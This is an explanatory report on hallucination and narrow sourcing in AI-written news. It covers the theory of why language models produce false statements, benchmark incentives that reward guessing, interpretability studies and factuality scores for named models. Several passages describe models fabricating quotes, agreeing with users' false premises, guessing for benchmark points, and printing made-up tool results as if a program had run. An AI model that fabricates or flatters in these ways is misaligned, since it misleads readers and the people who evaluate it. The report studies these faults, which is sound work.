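# Hallucination and Narrow Sourcing in AI-Generated Text: Risks to News Accuracy and What Safeguards Achieve

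## What are hallucination and narrow sourcing, and where do they touch the news?

Hallucination and narrow sourcing are two faults in AI-generated text. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. Narrow sourcing means drawing on a small or uniform set of claims, outlets, owners or languages when a wider set exists. Both matter for news because people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about current events, and reporters and publishers use the same models to prepare articles. The assistants answer in prose and usually search the web first. Narrow sourcing is harder for readers to notice than hallucination because every sentence in a narrowly sourced answer may be true.

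### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, write this out for a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens:

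P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and everything written so far, and none measures whether the text is true. On their account, a hallucination occurs when the model assigns a false answer a higher probability than the correct one, such as "Toronto" over "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada. Since software often picks tokens partly at random, a false answer can also appear when it is only fairly likely.

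Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from training alone. It is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge goes stale. A model whose training ended in spring has no information about an election held that summer. Retrieval fills the gap. A search system finds documents, and software inserts them into the prompt before the model writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the formula above, retrieval changes only x. A model with five news articles in its prompt still writes by probability. It can combine a figure from one article with a name from training in a single sentence, and the wording doesn't show the reader which source each came from.

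Grounding means basing each statement on identified evidence. The links in an assistant's answer are meant to show that evidence, and a citation check tests whether each cited page exists and supports the statement attached to it.

### Two senses of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", so the test is whether a statement matches the facts. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, it gave three different titles, all wrong.

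In the other sense, a hallucination is output that the source given to the model does not support. Anh-Hoang and colleagues give the example of a model that gives Einstein's birthplace as Berlin when its input has it as Ulm. They call this kind of contradiction an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source does not contain and that nobody can immediately rule out.

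A statement can be a hallucination in one sense of the term but not the other. Suppose a model summarises an article about a bridge closure and adds the year the bridge opened, which is correct but does not appear in the article. If the article also gives the wrong closing date and the model copies it, that part of the summary is supported by the source but false. An editor can spot the added year in minutes by comparing the summary with the article, but catching the wrong date requires information from outside the article. Two "hallucination rates" are therefore comparable only when they were measured using the same definition.

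Researchers use the word "hallucination", though some people object to it. PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the Associated Press, whose style guide many American newsrooms follow, received a request on the social network Bluesky to ban the word as "an inaccurate, industry-friendly term".

A model can abstain, which means declining to answer a question or stating that the answer is not known. OpenAI argues that this makes hallucinations avoidable, and blames their persistence on training and tests that reward guessing. Other questions need a correction because they contain a false premise, or wrong assumption. An example is "Why did the finance minister resign?" when the minister is still in office. A model that gives a reason repeats the user's error and adds an invented explanation.

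### Types of error in news

"False" is too broad a category for the errors in AI answers about the news. In an invented article, a reporter writes that burglaries in a city fell by 10% this year, according to provisional police figures, while assaults rose, and that the new police chief presented the figures on Tuesday. If a reader asks an AI assistant whether the city is getting safer, the answer could go wrong in at least five ways.

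| Error | What goes wrong | What the answer might contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | The model invents a specific item, such as a quotation, person, event or reference | A quotation from a criminologist who does not exist |
| Misattribution | The content is real and the named source is wrong | The 10% figure, credited to the mayor |
| Outdated fact | The statement used to be true | The name of the previous police chief |
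| Lost qualifier | A hedge or condition drops out | "Burglaries fell by 10%", without "provisional" |
| Misleading omission | Something that would change the reader's conclusion is missing | The fall in burglaries, without the rise in assaults |

Fabrication is usually the easiest to prove. In a June 2026 Techdirt post tagged *hallucinations*, Josh Richman listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. None of them exists, which the EFF could establish from its own staff list.

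The other types are more debatable. Final police figures may later confirm that "burglaries fell by 10%", but the source does not support the claim on the day. An outdated name often comes from parametric knowledge, though a model that retrieves an old page will make the same mistake. Misleading omission does not fit either sense of hallucination, because each sentence can be true and supported. A test that checks answers one sentence at a time will miss it.

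### Narrow sourcing

Omission leaves out something that was in the model's source, whereas with narrow sourcing the missing material may never have reached the model. Narrow sourcing can occur at three levels.

Sourcing can be narrow in its claims, its outlets and owners, or its languages. An answer can cite many pages and still repeat only the few most common statements about a topic. Ten links may lead to ten newspapers in one chain that all printed the same article. A question in English about a Turkish election may bring back only English pages, although most of the reporting is in Turkish.

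A hypothetical example shows that narrow sourcing is independent of accuracy. A hospital in a bilingual region will close its maternity ward in May, and a reader asks why. One assistant answers that, according to the health authority, the hospital could not recruit enough midwives. The authority did say this, and the assistant links to three newspapers that confirm it, but all three have the same owner and reprinted the authority's press release. The answer omits that the midwives' union disputes the explanation and that a paper in the region's other language has published budget documents pointing to a funding cut. The answer is accurate, but it relies on one press release, one newspaper owner and one language. A second assistant cites the authority, the union and five independently owned papers in both languages, but falsely states that the ward closed in March, a date that none of its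 sources gives.

The two faults can also make each other worse. If the press release had given the wrong closing date, the first assistant could have repeated it and cited three links that agreed. All three links trace back to that one release, but to a reader they would look like corroboration.

Two indices measure narrowness. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use for market concentration, is the sum of squared percentage shares. Here it measures how concentrated citations or readers are among outlets or owners, with a maximum of 10,000 when a single outlet or owner has them all. In the hospital example, the first assistant's citations score about 3,333 by outlet (three shares of a third each) but 10,000 by owner, so the choice of what to count can greatly change the result.

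Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure from ecology, runs in the opposite direction, so a higher number means more variety. It is the exponential of entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of each claim, and it gives the effective number of equally common claims. Four claims that appear equally often score 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of what a model writes and the others 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6. Neither index measures whether the claims are true.

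### How AI text reaches readers

Hallucination and narrow sourcing reach news readers most directly through AI assistants and the AI summaries that search engines such as Google and Bing now show separately from ordinary results. Reporters also use models to transcribe, summarise or draft, and an editor may review the output before publication. Automated sites publish machine-written articles with little or no such review. Richman, whose Techdirt post lists News-USA Today among these sites, says they use AI because it is cheaper than journalists' salaries.

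Surveys measure the assistant route best. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly *Digital News Report*. The chapter on assistants, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% of respondents use them for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure is 17% in the youngest age group, compared with 15% of under-25s a year earlier, and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette reported from the same data that weekly use rose to 14% in South Korea and 12% in Greece but did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States.

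The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, did find a rise. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults got news from assistants at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Pew's survey came later than the Oxford one and used a looser measure than weekly use, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Even fewer US adults, 8%, used assistants for election information, according to Van Green (2026) in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

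Far more people come across AI text without asking for it than use AI to get news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of the report's authors, states that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI answers in search within the past week. Also in 2026, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news, while 9% used AI for news in the six countries with earlier data, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of U.S. adults come across search summaries often or extremely often, up from 45%, though part of that rise may be people learning to notice them.

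These search figures overstate exposure to AI-written news because they cover searches of every kind. The Reuters Institute also notes that Google turns off its summaries for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, but leaves them on for background questions about the same events. Still, the overlap with news must be large, since seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes. Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, adds that they often do so to learn more about a story or to check whether it is true.

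Among people who use an assistant for news, Reuters Institute data show that 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 33% ask the assistant to judge whether a news source is reliable. Asked why they use it, 35% mention compiling stories from different outlets. Narrow sourcing would most damage judging reliability and compiling stories, because the user relies on the assistant for breadth and can't easily see what it left out.

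Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from AI assistants told Pew they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. This is the share of people who notice errors, so it can't be used as an error rate. Trust is still high. Simon found that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. The Reuters Institute asked a different question in more countries and found trust at 44% among assistant users and 17% among everyone else.

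It is harder to establish whether readers open the links. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from an assistant to the original news source, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These self-reports may overstate how often people click. The gap mostly reflects how few people use assistants for news. Only 9% did in those markets, so the 4% amounts to more than four in ten users. Those who click through from an assistant are more likely than search or social media users to say they do so to verify the news or learn more about its source.

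## Why do language models make things up?

A language model can produce false statements even if its training text contains no errors. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang explain why in the September 2025 preprint behind OpenAI's post on hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

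Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text, producing a base model. Post-training then uses examples and feedback to turn the base model into an assistant. On this account, pretraining creates hallucinations, and the way developers grade models keeps post-training from removing them.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

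The proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Take all plausible texts and split them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the text valid. Otherwise label it an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

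hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both lead to hallucination. It may give an error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so that the test labels it valid. The model then writes that error more than twice as often as it appears in the test, where each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the examples. Or it may give valid texts a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold as much total probability as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

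The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. A weather forecaster would meet a similar standard if the average forecast chance of rain matched the share of rainy days. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's score on its training objective.

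The theorem would be false without δ, the term for miscalibration. A program that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free archive. Both are poor models of language and badly calibrated, so the bound is consistent with their hallucination rate of zero.

For a well-calibrated model, errors depend on how hard it is to tell valid statements from invalid ones. OpenAI illustrates this with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn from millions of photos to label pets "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to label them with their birthdays, because nothing in the picture reveals the date. Spelling can be learned the way cat and dog labels can, so models rarely misspell. But a person's birthday, like a pet's, has one right value and 364 wrong ones that look just as plausible.

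Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1, but counting letters is hard for models because they process text as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better model can fix this kind of mistake, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that never appeared in the training text.

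### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be new, based on how many items have occurred exactly once so far. If 200 of 1,000 records concern people who appear nowhere else in the set, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next record will concern somebody new. OpenAI's preprint applies this method to training data to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

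The full bound applies to arbitrary facts, whose answers follow no pattern. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, N the number of examples and |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. With a billion training examples, the next term subtracts another half point, so the minimum error rate for a calibrated model falls from 20% to about 19%. With only a million examples, that term subtracts nearly 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%. The bound is therefore useful mainly for the very large training sets that developers use. A matching upper bound shows that some calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so the lower bound is fairly tight.

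Facts that appear once in the training data are used to estimate how many facts the model has not seen. They are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it has at least seen them. *Innovation* (2026) states that, under similar assumptions, a calibrated model's hallucination rate roughly equals the probability of the unseen facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) adds that miscalibration could lower the rate. The empirical support comes largely from simulations. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites work by Miao and Kearns in which hallucination varied with the novelty of the training set, as the theory predicts. In such simulations researchers know every true fact in advance, which nobody does for a commercial assistant.

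Local news is full of facts that appear only once. Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and the notes of town meetings. Suppose a weekly paper reports that a council voted 7 to 4 to close a footbridge, and quotes the clerk. The count can't be inferred from general facts about councils or bridges, and perhaps no other outlet repeated the figure or the quotation. But training text contains thousands of council votes and clerks' statements, so a model can invent one in exactly the right style. A model is much less likely to misstate a president's remark that hundreds of outlets carried.

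This account fits invented references less well. Models are notorious for them, even though a book or article usually appears many times in training data because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

There is stronger evidence that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to that fact and had it finish the statement or answer a question. They then asked about the same fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions, such as where a band played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that venue. The best models had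 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall rate for rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

The definitions account for some of that gap. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two heavily prompted tasks, but as known only if it succeeded on all four questions. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, so results for Wikipedia facts are a poor guide to how models handle a council's minutes. For obscure local facts, the explanation based on unseen data still looks roughly right, but a wrong answer about a moderately well-known person or event may well concern a fact the model has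 stored.

### Why later training leaves guesses in place

Post-training reduces hallucination, but OpenAI attributes much of what remains to the way developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none, so a model tuned for high scores will learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Accuracy scores can also hide large differences in error rates. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than a newer model but made almost three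 times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors. If the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2 for this threshold, but its own formula yields 3, as does the *Nature* version.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model scores better by abstaining.

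| Chance that the guess is right | Average score when errors cost nothing | Average score when errors cost 3 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. They also argue that developers should build these stated penalties into the main benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests that few people look at.

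They tried it on four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so they would look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, a version of the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty for errors. When each error lost a model 3 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

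So scoring can reverse which of two systems looks better. The experiment doesn't show that grading caused the hallucinations in current assistants. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules. The test also differs from normal use, because people rarely tell an assistant how confident it should be before it answers.

Besides grading, human preferences shape models in post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and that assistants trained on such ratings learn to agree. This is a particular danger when a question contains a false premise, because raters may like a correction less than an answer that goes along with the mistake.

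### Known and unknown names

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has the relevant information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers traced how features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, strengthen or suppress one another. They found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses that circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays on for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, so the model declines.

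When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

Anthropic found that similar misfires can occur without any intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognising the name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up something plausible. If this carries over to news, models could be more likely to invent facts about moderately well-known people than about complete unknowns. A regional politician's name may appear in hundreds of articles, none of which records how she voted on a particular bill. However, Anthropic did not test news questions, and it cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts.

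Later researchers have looked for such signals in individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate, which raised hopes of a simple detector. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the predictive neurons differ between fields of knowledge, so a detector built for one field may fail in another. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found a few neurons that recur across datasets and related models. The paper does not claim that these neurons are the mechanism of hallucination, and proposes switching them off one at a time as the next test.

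Hallucination may have more than one mechanism. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on questions that invite common misconceptions, the parts of the model associated with evaluating claims did too little to inhibit misleading associations. On ordinary factual questions, the parts associated with recall failed to work together. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found neurons in the model Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one named subject. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that subject, and activating it was often enough to steer the model towards them. This fits the finding of Calderon and colleagues that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it. Much of this work uses small open models, so it is unclear how far it applies to the largest assistants.

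### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that no computable model can be free of hallucination, whatever its size or training. Their main proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They list all models as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ gives, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ gives, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one question. A further theorem extends this to infinitely many questions per model. Its printed construction pairs each model with only one question, but listing every model infinitely often fixes this.

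They also use the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. A model that answers yes or no every time must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, somebody could put the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for the rest, which would give them the algorithm Turing ruled out. Finally, a model of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

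None of these proofs rules out a model that abstains. The halting argument allows only yes or no as answers, and diagonalisation counts "I don't know" as wrong by defining the correct answer as something else. OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything outside its range. According to the preprint, errors are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining makes them calibrated. In a talk on the OpenAI work, Vempala said post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

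The mathematical results are compatible. No model can answer every question correctly, but a model can avoid false answers by leaving some questions unanswered. Whether refusal is also a failure remains in dispute. Mohsin and colleagues reasonably treat it as a form of incompleteness, but an admitted gap does much less harm to someone reading about an election than an invented result does.

The counterexample makes abstention look easier than it is. The database program has explicit limits, whereas a general assistant has to estimate its own from signals that are sometimes wrong. Reducing errors may also narrow the range of what a model can say. The preprint cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full variety of valid text. *Hallucination Rates in Language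 Generation* (2026) considers generators that may make errors forever, but only at a limited rate. It finds a strict hierarchy, in which higher permitted rates allow more collections of languages to be generated, though some can't be generated whatever the rate. These results concern abstract languages and can't readily be turned into an error rate for ChatGPT, but they suggest that pushing error rates very low might restrict an assistant to a narrow set of safe statements.

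### Breaking news and wrong sources

The theory of pretraining errors assumes that the training text is accurate and that questions resemble it. News often violates both assumptions. The share of facts that appear only once in an old archive can't be used to estimate how much has happened since training ended, and some facts the model learned correctly are now out of date. The preprint lists this kind of mismatch between training and use as a separate cause of error but gives no bound for it. A web search can supply newer articles, but if it finds nothing conclusive, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.

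The proof also does not cover errors in the training text, although the preprint acknowledges that models reproduce them. Unlike a fact that appears once, a false report copied by fifty websites appears repeatedly in training, and the model may learn it as firmly as the name of a capital city. An early death toll, for example, can circulate far more widely than its correction. Mohsin and colleagues list conflicting sources as a cause of hallucination, and those are hard to fit into a model of arbitrary facts with one correct answer per question.

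The theory is also coarse about longer answers, because it counts any text with at least one falsehood as an error. An article with one wrong date is in the same category as an article that is wrong throughout, and misleading omissions don't count as errors. Longer articles are more likely to contain an error. If an article makes 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such articles will contain an error.

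## How is fabrication measured?

Most tests count fabrication as part of a wider hallucination rate, so an invented quotation counts the same as a wrong date. The tests differ mainly in what they compare a model's answer with: an answer key, evidence from the web, the document the model is summarising, or its other answers to the same question. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

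### Short questions with one right answer

In the simplest test, researchers give a model factual questions that each have one short answer, and mark every reply as right, wrong or declined. The format became standard with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. Counting declined replies separately lets researchers tell a model that guesses from one that abstains.

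Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers every question, model B declines when its confidence is low, and model C always declines.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 55 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | 45 | 10 | 0 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 20% | 0% |

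A ranks first on accuracy, although it makes more than four times as many errors as B. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones puts B well ahead. With a penalty of k points per error, A scores 55 − 45k and B scores 50 − 10k, so B wins at any penalty above a seventh of a point. C does best in the last row, although it is useless.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, report all three measures for a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A program built on GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", for instance, became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The models get no search tool, and their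 instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another AI model marks each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The two main scores are then:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, when it could have abstained, not that half of all its answers are false. A model that answers nearly every question correctly can have a high rate and still make few errors.

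In November 2025 only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for errors. Even the model that refused most often in their tests attempted 42% of the questions.

### What the newest models score

Scores have risen a long way in a year. In this table, the figures marked "about" follow from the published ones by arithmetic.

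| Model and setting | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67.2% | about 24% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Since November 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

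The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably larger than the table shows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

Fable 5.1 is a real example of the choice between models A and B. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and had the highest accuracy of any model until then. But its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5, so its net score stayed level. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 similarly abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and had a slightly lower net score.

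Google's Gemini 4 is among the more cautious models. Two versions of it, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current test. Neither is in the top three for net score. Third place is 64, which implies that each version answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Each gets at most about 4 questions in 100 wrong, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. A model that answers more questions correctly may be more useful to a reporter who will check every fact, but a reader who checks nothing is safer with Gemini.

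A low rate alone proves little, though. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as the best at 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined to answer almost every question.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three on the current test for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score. An earlier release, GPT-6 Astra, shows how much a model can improve by getting better at declining questions it can't answer. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

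OpenAI gave a very different figure for the same model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the company's launch post. The post first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and about a day after launch as 4.2% again. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Noise of that size is about as large as Astra's 4.2% rate.

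The 4.2% and 51% figures are compatible because OpenAI used an internal test, while Artificial Analysis chose hard questions and left every correct answer out of the denominator. But the lower figure is hard for outsiders to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, omits even the number of test items. With 500 items, the 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, and a fall to 2% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points.

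Laboratories also test for fabrication more directly, by asking a model to use something it doesn't have, such as a missing attachment or a database it cannot reach. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided hallucination on 84.8% of prompts that assumed a missing tool, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often printed made-up results as if a program had run. Honest responses to prompts with false premises rose much less, from 76% to 80%. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the 2024 question set, correct answers rose from about 46% to 70.2%.

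All of these scores are indirect evidence about fabrication in news. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern facts that first became public in 2025, all are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The test measures what models know from training, whereas an assistant asked about yesterday's council meeting would normally search. Müller and colleagues point out that developers can also tune models to a fixed set of questions. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping 90% of its original questions private. When it launched version 1.1, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public ones.

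### Splitting long answers into claims

A news answer usually runs to several sentences, so a single score for the whole answer is too coarse. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into individual claims and measures the share that a reference source supports. The sentence "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the footbridge, which opened in 1962" can be split into four claims: the council voted to close the bridge, the count was 7 to 4, the vote took place on Tuesday, and the bridge opened in 1962. If the reference source is a newspaper report that supports the first three claims but not the year, the sentence scores 75%.

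Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia, which contains little about council votes. Jerry Wei and colleagues used a wider range of evidence in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In their system, SAFE, a language model splits the text into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself. It then runs Google searches for each claim and decides whether the results support it.

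Later versions mostly change which claims they count and how fast they check them. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and VeriFastScore (2025) trains a single model to extract and check claims in one pass. OpenAI applies the approach to prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader that can search the web. AIgazine, citing the company's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The two figures are compatible because, at an error rate of 0.8% per claim, an answer with seven or eight independent claims has a roughly 6% chance of containing at least one error. A developer can quote the lower rate per claim, but the rate per response better describes the whole answers that readers receive.

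Some claims can't be checked, which seriously weakens claim-by-claim scores as a measure of fabrication. In the footbridge example, a strict test that counts the unsupported year as an error gives the sentence 75%, while a lenient test that discards uncheckable claims gives it 100%. If a model invents a remark by a council clerk, a web page is unlikely to deny that she said it, so the lenient test drops the claim and the fabrication doesn't lower the score. The strict test would penalise a true detail that appeared only in a printed local paper. Claim-by-claim scores are therefore most reliable on well-documented subjects, where models fabricate least.

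Precision, the share of claims that are supported, also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An assistant that writes only "The council voted on Tuesday" scores 100%. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding recall, which divides the number of supported claims by K, the number a reader is assumed to want, up to a maximum of 1. With K at 20, four supported claims give a recall of only 20%. But recall counts all supported facts equally, regardless of importance. An answer about crime could list twenty supported facts about falling burglaries, never mention that assaults rose, and score 100% on both precision and recall.

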